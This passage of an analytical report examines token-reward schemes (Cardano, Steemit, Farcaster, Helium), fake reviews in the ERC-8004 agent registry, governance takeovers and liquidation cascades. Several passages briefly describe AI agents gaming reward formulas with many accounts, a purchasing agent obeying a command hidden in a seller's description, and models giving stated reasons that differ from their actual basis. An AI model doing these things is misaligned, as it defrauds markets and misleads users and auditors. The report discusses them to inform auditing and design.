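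Cardano's bonus for pledging was supposed to prevent this, but 95.6 per cent of its budget goes unclaimed and returns to the reserve. Of the 48 organisations that control enough coins to fill a pool, 42 pledge less than 2 per cent. Ten of those 42 are exchanges or companies that run pools for institutions, and they can't pledge customers' coins. The other 32 could pledge more but choose not to.

### Why the pledge bonus failed

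Henin notes that pledging earns an operator at most 0.68 per cent a year, compared with 2.3 per cent for delegating. This comparison seems wrong, because Blockchain Technology Lab explains that pledged coins also earn the ordinary reward. The bonus should be added to the 2.3 per cent, and 0.68 is almost exactly 0.3 × 2.3. An operator who filled a pool with its own coins would therefore earn about 3 per cent.

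A better explanation is that delegators don't notice the bonus. If the operator of a full pool pledges 1 per cent of its coins, every member's return rises from 2.3 to about 2.307 per cent. For someone with 800 ADA, the extra reward is about 0.06 ADA a year, or 1.4 cents at Henin's price of 25 cents per coin. The simulated holders would move their coins for a difference that small, but *Competition in Crypto Staking* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2026) found no systematic response from real delegators when operators changed their pledges.

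The same delegators do respond to fees, which are easy to see. Large pools that cut their fees gained about 15 per cent more coins than similar pools, and those that raised fees lost 7 to 8 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that fees take only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, even though more than 60 per cent of delegators never change pools. About 10 per cent of delegators, who hold 30 per cent of the coins, watch fees closely enough to keep them low for everyone. Their main sample leaves out exchanges and high-fee pools, which makes the market look more competitive than it is, but the response to fee changes is still good evidence of competition.

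The bonus formula also discourages small operators. A pool at 10 per cent of the maximum size earns at most 1 per cent of the full bonus. Some operators also get a smaller bonus if they pledge more. In a pool at 30 per cent of the maximum size, the bonus peaks when the operator owns about 71 per cent of the pool's coins, and is 16 per cent lower if the operator owns all of them.

*CIP 50* would replace the bonus with a strict limit, letting a pool earn rewards on no more than 100 times its pledge. Someone with 100,000 ADA to pledge could then earn rewards on at most 10 million ADA, however many pools they opened. But exchanges, which can't pledge, would earn nothing on their customers' ADA and would presumably oppose the change. Henin (2026) rejects the proposal as a stand-alone fix and says fees would also need to change.

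Trying to fix a reward scheme can make it worse. When the University of Edinburgh group simulated an alternative bonus, more operators split their pools, because the new formula gave rich holders less reason to keep their pledge in one place. Cardano's *Utilization-Scaled Pledge Bonus*, which would increase the bonus as a pool fills up, is still only a proposal. Input Output lists the pledge setting as 0.3, the same as in the 2022 simulations.

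### The schemes compared

| | Steemit | Farcaster | Helium | Cardano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Good posts | Good posts and an active network | Useful radio coverage | About 500 independent operators |
| Paid for | Votes weighted by stake | Nominations, activity and engagement | Signals between hotspots, and customers' data | Coins in a pool, up to a cap, plus a pledge |
| How people exploited it | Sold and rented votes | Farmed posts and replies | Could register false locations; extent unknown | Opened several pools |
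| Measured result | Apparent vote sales after 16% of transfers | More posts under DEGEN, no clear gain in quality | 400,000 hotspots; 73% of messages received in one test | 83 organisations hold 77% of productive stake; low fees |
| Repair | Downvotes and a penalty for early votes | Secret formula; sharing with followers | Minimum distance between witnesses | New formulas proposed, pledge setting unchanged |
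| Latest data | August 2018 | April 2025 | Early 2022 | April 2026 |

Three explanations could account for these results. Rewards may work when the desired contribution is easy to verify, when fake identities are expensive, or when outside customers pay. With four schemes and three explanations, almost any theory will fit some of the evidence, so differences within a scheme are more useful than differences between schemes.

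### Cheap verification

The explanation that best fits is that token rewards produce what a network can easily check. Cardano's network can easily check whether an operator produced a block, and missed blocks cost it only 0.5 per cent of its reward budget. It can't check whether two pools have the same owner, and it got far fewer independent operators than intended. The same rules and the same people produced both results. Helium similarly got plenty of hotspots, which it could count, but uncertain coverage, which it could check only indirectly.

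Bitcoin avoids the problem by paying for something anyone can check almost instantly. As Li and Palanisamy explain, its miners compete to solve puzzles, and the winner adds the next block. It doesn't matter who finds the solution. However, the solutions have no other use, and a network that wants good summaries can't check summaries this way.

The reward rules also have to include a way to verify who owns what. Analysts can often work this out from public information. Henin, for example, identified the organisations behind Cardano's pools from details such as names and shared computers. But if rewards depended on ownership, operators would start to hide it, which would make it much harder to identify.

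### Expensive identities

Steemit weighted votes by stake, so fake accounts added no voting power. Rich holders still exploited the scheme by renting out their own voting power.

A Farcaster account cost $7 a year in 2023 and $2 from August 2024. Yang and colleagues saw no significant rise in registrations when the fee fell, which suggests that the fee had not been deterring many fake accounts. There appeared to be an incentive to create them, because three-quarters of the people paid by Farcaster's own programme received $1, so an account that qualified twice could cover the $2 fee.

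Helium offers some support for the explanation, because its hotspots were $400 each, which made owning many expensive, and most owners had only one or two. But honest buyers faced the same price, so the low ownership numbers may only show that few people wanted more.

### Outside customers

Payments from customers should help too, but real customers are hard to count, as Bittensor's disputed revenue and the self-payments on x402 show. On Farcaster, tips are the closest thing to readers paying for posts, and they came to about $290,000, compared with $51.8 million from the three programmes. Tipping followed the number of active users fairly closely, while programme rewards came in bursts. People who received tips in DEGEN went on to get more likes, but tips in most other tokens had no such effect.

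Cardano is a problem for this explanation. It pays its operators from a reserve of coins as well as transaction fees, yet they produce blocks very reliably. Customers seem to matter most when the network can't check the work. One test would be to compare the reliability of Helium hotspots that earn mostly from carrying customers' data with that of hotspots that earn mostly from proving coverage.

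### Results that fit none of the three

None of these explanations fits Cardano's concentration well. Many of the largest operators are well-known companies that analysts can identify, so they aren't using fake identities, and their customers chose them. Many people probably leave their coins with an exchange because it is convenient and don't care how many pools it runs, even though the designers wanted independent operators.

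The difference between DEGEN and Farcaster's own programme doesn't fit either. Both ran on the same site, where accounts were cheap, and neither had a good measure of quality or any outside customers. But only DEGEN led people to post more. It also paid almost 100 times as much in total, so the simplest explanation is that people respond to larger rewards.

### From people to AI agents

AI agents would probably exploit some of these schemes faster than people did. Steemit's users learned that the penalty ended after 30 minutes and set their bots accordingly. An agent could read the published formula, simulate a few thousand strategies and find the best one before the first payment. It could also open accounts by itself and write different posts for each. Helium's scheme would be the hardest of the four to exploit this way because it requires a $400 radio, which an agent can't copy.

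But agents could make some schemes work better. Cardano's designers assumed that delegators would compare returns carefully, but most people don't. An agent that manages someone's ADA could check every pool every five days, when Cardano calculates rewards, and would notice a difference of 1.4 cents a year. If many delegators used such agents, operators would have a stronger reason to pledge, and the network might behave more like the simulation. Such agents would not help with customers who leave their coins on an exchange.

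Agents are also easier to test than people. An auditor could give a copy of an agent a voting account and a fake offer to buy its votes, then repeat the test with a hundred different offers. If the agent accepted any of them, its developer could retrain it and run the same tests again.

However, auditors need access to the agent for this, and a public ledger shows only its wallet. Owners would also have to want to retrain the agent, and someone who earns $1.5 million by renting out votes has no reason to change the agent that arranges the rentals. Retraining is therefore most useful against behaviour that owners dislike or that a platform can punish. A scheme that makes cheating profitable for owners still needs better rules.

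### Which schemes researchers study

Published studies probably make token rewards look worse than they are, because visible failures attract more research than quiet successes, and public ledgers make some failures easy to count. Li and Palanisamy could search 18 million transfers for signs of vote buying, but they had no way to count the good posts people wrote only because Steemit paid them.

A different bias makes them look better, because these four schemes grew large enough to study and many others disappeared before they could. Yang and colleagues looked for tokens with sustained use among Farcaster's users. Only four of the 440,274 tokens in users' wallets met all their criteria, and they added USDC, which narrowly missed one. The programmes they compared are among the most successful on the site, and even those showed no clear improvement in quality.

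## Opacity, fragmentation and concentration in deployed networks

Researchers could count vote sales on Steemit and self-payments on x402 because anyone can read a public ledger. An agent about to pay a stranger has only a few seconds, and it needs information about one seller rather than the overall patterns that researchers had months to find. ERC-8004, a standard for registering and reviewing agents on a blockchain, is meant to make a ledger useful for that decision.

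### A register with many empty entries

ERC-8004, a standard for registering and reviewing agents, went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Anyone can add an agent to the first register, which gives the agent a number and lets its owner link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. A second register holds reviews. The standard also describes a third, for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched it on these blockchains by May.

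*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and review up to 13 May 2026. By then people had registered 173,473 agents, but 53 per cent of those on Ethereum and 37 per cent of those on Base had no link to a file. Only about 12,000 agents had a valid file that listed at least one service (3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base). The abstract describes these services as live, but the researchers counted what the files declared, so fewer may have worked.

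An owner may leave an entry empty to reserve a place before the agent is ready, so an empty entry isn't necessarily a fraud. But most of the empty entries will probably stay empty, because owners who add a file later usually do so within a day.

It is also hard to tell from wallet counts how concentrated ownership is. On Ethereum, 1 per cent of wallets own 58.5 per cent of the agents, and the Gini coefficient is 0.73. On BNB Smart Chain the coefficient is only 0.13, which suggests that ownership is very equal. Yet 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain, have the same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". They may come from thousands of people using the same tool or from one operator using thousands of wallets.

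### Reviews for a few cents or less

By May the register held about 155,000 reviews. Owners can't review an agent from the address that owns it, but anyone else can, without having used the agent or paid for anything. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 41 per cent of the reviewed agents had no link to a file, so it is hard to see how a customer would have found their services.

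The simplest score for an agent, the average of its reviews, is unreliable because reviewers use different scales and the contract accepts almost any number. On Ethereum, some reviewers gave 4 out of 5 while others gave 86 out of 100 under the same label, and on Base, 730 reviews recorded revenue instead of a rating. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews that averaged 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

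Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average more slowly by adding reviews of 100. If an agent has n reviews that average m, raising the average to a target t takes n(t − m)/(100 − t) such reviews. An agent with four reviews that average 80 needs four more to reach 90, though the typical agent in the study needed only one.

Submitting a review costs only gas, a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. To gauge the money at stake, the study looks at agents on Base that had received payments the researchers could trace. The typical one had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of a review. This comparison is rough because a fraudster wants an agent's future customers, not its past income. The 70-cent figure also suggests that there has been very little to steal so far.

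The designers of ERC-8004 warn against using the plain average, and the contract makes anyone who asks for a score choose which reviewers to count. That is sensible, but the buyer then has to know which reviewers are honest. The designers expected other services to rate the reviewers, but the study found none in place.

### How the study flagged Sybils

A new wallet needs the blockchain's own coin to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it some. The researchers traced each reviewer's first funding back to its source, through other wallets if necessary, and flagged reviewers that shared a source. They flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base. Without the flagged reviewers' reviews, 16 per cent of the reviewed agents on Ethereum, 78 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 87 per cent on Base would have no reviews left.

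The rule can wrongly flag innocent people, such as strangers who fund their wallets from the same exchange. Ling and colleagues excluded exchanges when they grouped x402 wallets, but the ERC-8004 study describes no such step. Tracing money back through several wallets makes these errors more likely, because many trails eventually lead to an exchange.

The rule can also miss real Sybils, for example when an operator funds each wallet from a different exchange, and it excludes wallets funded by smart contracts. In a separate check, the researchers found an operator on Base who had funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards.

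On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the reviews there. In 73 per cent of their reviews, the score was exactly 70. Independent customers would not behave like this, so the wallets' behaviour is better evidence that the reviews were not independent than their shared funder is.

But 70 is an odd score for someone trying to promote an agent. For the typical agent with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged ones raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged wallets may therefore belong to automated rating services or to developers running tests. A company that uses 20 wallets to rate every agent may not intend to deceive anyone, but it would still mislead a buyer who took the wallets for 20 customers.

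### Three kinds of opacity

A buyer may want to know who controls an agent, whether its past deals were real, and why it acted as it did. A ledger helps more with some of these questions than with others.

| Question | What the ledger records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the agent? | Addresses, and the money that moved between them | The people or companies behind the addresses |
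| Was the deal real? | Any payment made on the blockchain | Whether the seller delivered, and whether buyer and seller were independent |
| Why did the agent act? | Nothing | The agent's instructions, information and reasoning |

Investigators can guess who controls an agent by tracing its money, but an owner who wants to hide can make this difficult. ERC-8004 also registers each agent as a token that its owner can sell, so a fraudster could buy an agent with two years of good reviews and start cheating its customers the next day. The ledger would show that the agent had moved to a new address, but a customer who checked only the review score wouldn't notice. Chaffer's non-transferable tokens would block such a sale, although an owner could still hand over the private key.

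The ledger is more useful for checking whether a deal took place. The researchers found that only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever made a signed USDC payment of the kind x402 uses. The ledger therefore supports very few of the reviews, though the others weren't necessarily invented, since those reviewers may have used free services or paid from another wallet.

Even a real payment may not show whom the customer hired. On Base, 669 reviews cited a particular x402 payment, but 668 of those payments went to one escrow contract that many sellers share, so the deposits don't identify the job. The rule flagged 92.6 per cent of reviews on Base whether or not they claimed a payment, so claiming one didn't make a review more trustworthy.

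The study recommends requiring each review to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. This would help against reviewers who have never dealt with the agent, but it wouldn't stop a seller from buying its own service for a cent and reviewing it.

The ledger records an agent's payments but not its reasons for making them. Suppose a purchasing agent pays $40 for data that another seller offers for $30. It might have needed the data sooner, taken the first offer, or obeyed a command hidden in the chosen seller's description. The ledger would show the same payment in each case. Publishing the agent's reasoning would be of limited help, because a language model's stated reasons can differ from what led to its choice. An auditor with access to the agent could learn more by testing whether a copy of it chooses differently when the offers are reordered or the hidden command is removed.

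Private marketplaces and public ledgers are opaque in different ways. The company that runs a private marketplace can check sellers' identities and ask customers whether their orders arrived, but outsiders usually can't check the company's records. On a public ledger, outsiders can find fake reviews, but often no one knows who wrote them.

### A limit on trust

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose a fix that doesn't depend on spotting the fakes. They cite a tracking site that listed more than 550,000 registered agents by October 2026, too many to check one by one.

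The system sets a monetary limit on every trust relationship. If a buyer's agent trusts a translation agent for $20, and the translation agent trusts a data seller for $10, the buyer's agent can pay the data seller up to $10, even though they have never dealt with each other. A smart contract sends the money to the seller and reserves $10 of trust along the chain until the buyer leaves feedback. Good feedback frees the reserved trust and creates a direct trust link between buyer and seller equal to the payment. Bad feedback permanently destroys the reserved trust.

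Under AgentValve, if honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a fraudster's identities, they can have at most $20 at risk at any time, however many identities the fraudster creates. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simpler rules, which raised an agent's trust level as it received more good reviews, the amount at risk grew in step with the number of fakes. Real buyers would probably extend trust more carefully than these rules do, so the comparison overstates AgentValve's advantage, but AgentValve's limit doesn't depend on the comparison.

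The limit only caps losses at any one time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If buyers don't notice bad work before the feedback deadline, the system frees the reserved trust and the fraudster can take another $20. After ten such rounds, honest agents have lost $200.

This protection is expensive for new sellers. Nobody trusts them yet, but they can buy a starting limit from a "TrustRoot", one of a few agents that the system assumes to be honest. The fee equals the limit and is nonrefundable. Someone who wants to sell a $50 report must first pay $50, and at a profit of $5 per report would need ten sales to recover it. A fraudster who joined only to steal $50 once would gain nothing, but a patient one could earn more trust through honest sales and cheat later.

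Payments also become more expensive. Zhang and colleagues put the fee at 4 to 21 cents for a payment over a direct link on Ethereum, and their figures imply 11 to 56 cents for a chain of eight links. For a request that costs a tenth of a cent, even the lowest fee would be 40 times the price. A cheaper blockchain would reduce the fee. The system would also refuse many honest payments at first. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried to route 100 payments of up to about $12. Even with their most generous settings, only half went through, and no route could have carried 44 of them.

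Nearly all payments succeeded in simulated networks where every agent had six links, but real networks may grow less evenly. If most newcomers link to the same few well-known agents, those agents will become gatekeepers, and whoever picks the TrustRoots will have power over who can start selling. AgentValve would then reduce the damage from fake identities by making the market more concentrated.

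### Records that don't join up

Records of what agents have done are harder to combine than payment standards. Competing payment standards probably aren't the main cause of fragmentation, since many of x402's potential rivals have joined its foundation.

The shared escrow contract on Base, for example, belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol, which accepts x402 payments and later pays the seller at an address recorded for the job. ERC-8004 also lets an agent list a payment address. The researchers compared the two sets of addresses and found no overlap. An agent can therefore use both systems, but a buyer can't match the agent's sales through the Agent Commerce Protocol to its reviews in ERC-8004.

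The study concludes that an agent's reputation on one blockchain doesn't transfer to another. Only 629 agents, or 0.4 per cent, claimed to have registered on more than one blockchain, and ERC-8004 has no way to verify such claims. The correlation between agents' review scores on two blockchains was 0.05 among 159 agents reviewed on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 among 28 agents reviewed on both Ethereum and Base.

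The correlations are weak support for that conclusion. Nearly all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, so the scores there barely distinguish good agents from bad ones. If most of the reviews are fake, there is also little real reputation to transfer. The design is better evidence, because each blockchain keeps its own register and nothing combines the scores.

Some divisions are deliberate. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, argues that agents that talk to one another in ordinary language could make switching between services almost free. Platforms that profit from keeping their customers therefore have a reason to stop outside agents from communicating freely. He also says walled gardens survive because they are less risky for the people and businesses in them.

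Rothschild offers no measurements, but the state of ERC-8004 supports his point about risk. Opacity in the open market can lead to fragmentation, because a buyer who finds thousands of empty entries and suspicious reviews may reasonably choose a company that checks its sellers and gives refunds, even if it charges more and won't let other agents in.

### Validator rewards and rival blockchains

*Tokenomics and blockchain fragmentation* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, attributes fragmentation to the way blockchains pay validators. Validators are the participants who check transactions and keep the ledger.

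Each validator in Shin's model decides whether to do its share of the work, which costs c. If at least a fraction k of the validators do the work, each of them receives a reward r. Otherwise, those who did the work lose c. A higher k makes the ledger harder to corrupt.

Validators know their own costs but not what the others will do. Shin shows that a validator who is undecided will regard every level of participation as equally likely. If k is two-thirds, the undecided validator sees a one-third chance that enough others will take part. In general the chance is 1 − k, so working is worthwhile only if r(1 − k) is at least c. The smallest reward that keeps the ledger running is therefore

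r = c/(1 − k).

If the work costs $1, the reward must be at least $2 when half of the validators have to take part, $3 when two-thirds do and $10 when 90 per cent do. No finite reward is enough if everyone has to take part.

Shin then argues that users have to pay for these rewards through fees, so a very secure blockchain needs enough congestion to keep fees high. People who can't afford the fees move to a new blockchain with a lower k, and the market splits. Only the reward and its effect on the number of users come from the model. Shin argues without a calculation that rivals would appear, and doesn't estimate how many, or whether users would pay higher fees to stay where everyone else is.

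The argument also doesn't easily explain the differences between actual blockchains. Ethereum and Solana both require validators with about two-thirds of the stake to agree before a transaction is final. The formula gives both the same minimum reward relative to cost, so it doesn't explain why Solana's fees are lower. And users don't have to pay the whole reward, because a network can pay validators in new tokens, as Bittensor does.

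Shin is right that better technology can't remove the extra reward that validators need because they are unsure about one another, but it can shrink that reward by lowering the cost of the work. The extra reward is ck/(1 − k), where c is the cost and k is the threshold. With a two-thirds threshold, cutting the cost from $1 to 1 cent cuts the extra reward from $2 to 2 cents. Validator rewards could plausibly push networks towards fragmentation, but Shin doesn't show that they make it inevitable.

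Shin cites a count of more than 60 active blockchains in late 2025, though the largest handled most of the transactions and Ethereum alone held about 55 per cent of all stablecoins. USDC on Ethereum and USDC on Solana are separate tokens. Thieves stole more than $2.5 billion from bridges between blockchains from 2021 to 2024. Still, the contract that dominated Bitquery's count for August 2026 moved more than $2 billion in USDC between blockchains that month. Money seems to move between them much more easily than reputation does.

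### When division helps

Separate networks compete for users. According to Shin, high fees on Ethereum drove users to Solana and Tron, and by late 2025 each of the three was collecting $500 million to $600 million a year in fees. A single network would have faced less pressure to keep its fees down.

Keeping reputations on each blockchain separate also helps keep fraud from spreading. If buyers on every blockchain accepted ERC-8004 reviews from the others, a forger would write all their fake reviews on Base, where a review costs about a twentieth of what it costs on Ethereum. The study therefore recommends making each blockchain's reviews reliable before combining them.

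Splitting a market into many networks hurts small sellers more than large ones. Suppose it costs $200 in time and fees to build a good record on one network. Building one on ten networks costs $2,000, which is 40 per cent of the yearly income of a seller who earns $5,000 but 0.04 per cent for one who earns $5 million. Large sellers could then be the only ones operating on every network, so fragmentation could leave fewer sellers in control of the market.

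Fragmentation also lets people move to another network when the rules of their current one change to their disadvantage. How useful this is depends on what they can take with them.

### Votes, captures and exits

Many networks let token holders vote on changes to the rules, usually with one vote per token. Holders can fix a bad rule without waiting for a company, but a few of them often control the result. In the typical Bittensor subnet, 1 or 2 per cent of wallets held most of the stake. Low turnout gives large holders more power, because if the owners of 10 per cent of the tokens vote, just over 5 per cent of all tokens is enough to win.

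Steem, the blockchain behind Steemit, shows how quickly control can change hands. Token holders elected 20 operators to run it. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and all their tokens counted toward each one. A group with 40 tokens could therefore win all 20 places against opponents with 35.

In February 2020 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company that ran Steemit, which owned roughly a fifth of the tokens on the Steem blockchain. The blockchain's operators feared that he would use these tokens to take over, so they changed the software to freeze them. In March, three exchanges used their customers' tokens to vote on Sun's side, and his candidates replaced all 20 operators. Two of the exchanges later withdrew their votes and said they had misunderstood what they were supporting.

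Sun's opponents left and later that month launched Hive, a copy of the blockchain that kept people's posts and balances but left out the company's tokens and those of some of its supporters. In May, Steem's new operators seized tokens worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, many belonging to people who had opposed the takeover.

Both sides had used their control of the software to seize or freeze other people's tokens. But Hive also shows an advantage of public ledgers over ordinary websites, because users who leave can take a copy of the whole ledger with them. Hive later required newly staked tokens to wait 30 days before they count in operator elections, which would have given people time to respond to the exchanges.

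In April 2022 an attacker used borrowed money to take over a vote at Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on Ethereum. Beanstalk's rules allowed a proposal to take effect after one day if it had two-thirds of the votes. The attacker submitted a proposal to send the project's money to the attacker's own wallet, waited a day, and borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker used the loan to get more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

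The one-day delay didn't help, because Beanstalk counted votes at the end of it. If the contract had counted only tokens that voters held before the proposal appeared, the borrowed money would have bought no votes. When Beanstalk reopened in August 2022, it had replaced automatic voting with a small group of people who held the keys and carried out the token holders' decisions.

Networks give votes to people with stakes because those people stand to lose money if they vote badly. In both takeovers, the deciding voters used other people's money. The exchanges put their customers' tokens at risk, and the Beanstalk attacker held the borrowed money for only a moment. A rule that weights votes by wealth therefore also needs a way to make voters bear the consequences of their votes.

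Concentrated control can speed up repairs as well as takeovers. Bittensor, where three employees hold the keys to the software, replaced its price-based formula after nine months. Control over Cardano's rules is more widely shared, and the network has left its pledge setting unchanged while the number of independent operators has fallen. Two networks are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a large group takes longer to agree, especially when some of its members profit from the problem.

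### Concentration or disorder

The networks that researchers have measured look more like markets that a few participants control than the uncontrolled market that critics of agent economies often describe. A small number of wallets own most of the agents on Ethereum and Base, two recipients accounted for most of the x402 listings on Base, and 83 organisations hold most of Cardano's productive stake.

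Some of this may be because researchers can easily calculate a wallet's share of the tokens but have no similar calculation for disorder. Concentration may also decrease as a network grows. Lui and Sun found less of it in Bittensor's older and larger subnets, although Cardano has become more concentrated.

ERC-8004's reviews are the best example of disorder because they have no common scale, no referee and no reliable way to exclude fakes. About three-quarters of the reviews on BNB Smart Chain came from wallets with the same funder. When a network has no effective rules and each review costs less than a cent, whoever automates reviewing first can easily post more reviews than everyone else. Disorder can therefore produce concentration, so it may be a mistake to treat the two as alternatives.

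Fragmentation can also hide concentration. Suppose ten networks are the same size, and a different company controls 60 per cent of each. No company has more than 6 per cent of the whole market, which looks very competitive. But an agent whose reputation counts on only one network still has to accept the terms of the company that controls that network. A regulator that measured only market-wide shares would miss this. It would also need to measure how many agents switch networks when fees rise, and how much business they lose by switching.

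## How harm could spread beyond the market and what might contain it

Fake reviews and captured votes mostly hurt people who chose to use the affected network. A faulty agent market can hurt many others only if it is permeable enough for its losses to reach them. The harm could spread within minutes, through forced sales and unpaid debts, or over decades, as institutions come to rely on agents and stop needing people.

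The fast route has precedents, but human traders and simple automated rules caused them, not AI agents. They are therefore better evidence of how markets fail than of how AI agents behave.

### The flash crash and the dispute over its cause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 5 per cent in a few minutes and regained most of the loss in about 20 minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, gives a central role to one investment fund's order to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

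High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. Volume was a poor measure of demand in that market, as it is on x402.

CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, rejected this account, saying that the order made up less than 9 per cent of trading while it was being executed and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were recovering. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell. In 2015 US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.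 He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but his plea doesn't establish how much the orders contributed to the crash. Experts with detailed trading records still disagree about what caused it, so a crash among anonymous agents would probably be even harder to explain.

Some of the losses fell on small investors who had told their brokers to sell automatically if prices dropped. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, suggested they could have lost more than $200 million. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from normal. Public blockchains offer no such remedy, and Algithami puts irreversible losses from flawed smart contracts in the billions of dollars.

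### Terra and the liquidations of October 2025

The value of TerraUSD, a stablecoin, depended mainly on a promise that anyone could swap one TerraUSD for $1 worth of newly created LUNA, a second token from the same project. The lower LUNA's price fell, the more LUNA each swap created, which pushed the price down further. Redeeming a million TerraUSD would create 12,500 LUNA at a price of $80, but 10 million at 10 cents. In May 2022, this loop destroyed almost all the value of both tokens within days.

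*Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) puts the loss of market value in Terra's collapse at $50 billion. It found that wealthier investors left first and lost much less than poorer ones. Investors could watch one another's withdrawals on the public ledger, which made the run faster. Terra isn't a clean example of drift, though, because its founder, Do Kwon, later pleaded guilty to fraud.

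The damage spread through loans. The hedge fund Three Arrows Capital had invested in LUNA and collapsed in June. Voyager Digital, which had lent it hundreds of millions of dollars, went bankrupt in July, and Voyager's customers lost part of their savings. Ordinary banks held little cryptocurrency, so the losses mostly stopped with crypto firms and their customers.

According to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), a surprise announcement of US tariffs on Chinese goods set off the crypto crash of 10 October 2025. Bitcoin fell 18 per cent below its record high. Within 24 hours, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions, meaning they closed them by force because the traders' deposits would soon no longer cover the losses.

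The $19 billion is the total size of the liquidated positions, not traders' losses. Traders held them largely in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. In an example from Tarun Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a price fall of about 10 per cent costs a trader the whole $1,000 deposit. If every liquidated position had been ten times the trader's deposit, as in that example, traders would have lost about $1.9 billion.

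Some traders who had bet correctly also suffered. When losers can't pay, an exchange may close winners' positions early, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts these closures at $2.05 billion that day on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain. The winners kept their gains up to that point, but those using the position to offset another risk lost that protection. Binance, a conventional crypto exchange, reimbursed $283 million.

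### A cascade in twelve minutes

Suppose a hundred agents each hold $100 of a token and owe $80. Their owners have told them to sell everything if their equity (the value of the holding minus the debt) falls below 10 per cent of the holding's value, a sensible precaution for anyone in debt. If the price falls 12 per cent, each agent has $88 of the token and $8 of equity, or about 9 per cent, so they all sell at once.

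Suppose bad news lowers the value of each holding by $1 a minute for 12 minutes, from $100 to $88, and each agent that sells lowers it by another 5 cents. No agent sells in the first 11 minutes. In the twelfth, all 100 agents sell, which lowers the value further, to $83.

Suppose instead that the owners choose different limits, so that five agents sell for every dollar of decline between $100 and $80. The first dollar of decline leads to five sales, which lower the value by another 25 cents. That makes one or two more agents sell, and so on until the total decline is about $1.33. After 12 minutes, 80 agents have sold and the value is $84. That is almost as low as before, but only about seven agents sold each minute.

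Slower selling matters because buyers can run out. If a rush of 100 sellers means each sale lowers the value four times as much, the value in the case with identical limits falls to $68. The agents then receive an average of $78 each, which is less than they owe, so the lenders lose money too.

| | Identical limits | Different limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents selling in the busiest minute | 100 | about 7 |
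| Agents that sell in total | 100 | 80 |
| Final value, if each sale lowers it by 5 cents | $83 | $84 |
| Final value, if a rush quadruples the effect | $68 | $84 |

Different limits also have a drawback. A $5 fall would make about 33 agents sell, whereas none would sell if all the limits were identical.

In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) measured this kind of feedback on Hyperliquid during the October crash using the branching ratio, the value of further forced sales that each dollar of forced sales sets off. In the example with different limits, the ratio is 25 cents. Two of the three estimates for Hyperliquid stayed below 20 cents, and Garcia Seuma considers the level of the third inflated. The initial shock seems to have caused most of the damage, since 88 per cent of the forced selling after the crash began came in the first half hour.

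Hyperliquid also has a backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions so that they don't reach the open market. It absorbed 63 per cent of the forced selling, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. This probably kept the feedback low, so the result may not apply to exchanges without a backstop.

The study covers feedback within a single exchange, but a sale on one exchange can also lower prices on others. An earlier paper in the same series, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), notes that Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the measurement there.

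### Grading the fast route

| Link | Evidence from past crashes | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants sell together | Strong | Weak: models share some habits in simulations |
| Their sales force others to sell | Strong for Terra, modest for Hyperliquid | None from deployed markets |
| Losses reach lenders and savers | Strong: Voyager's customers | None |
| Losses reach people with no money in the market | Strong for banks in 2008, weak for crypto | None |

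Agents built on the same model might choose the same selling limit. Bansal and colleagues found a first-offer bias in every model they tested, which makes this plausible, but their experiment didn't involve debt or falling prices. Researchers could test for shared limits cheaply by giving many copies of several models the same loan and the same falling price and recording when each copy sells.

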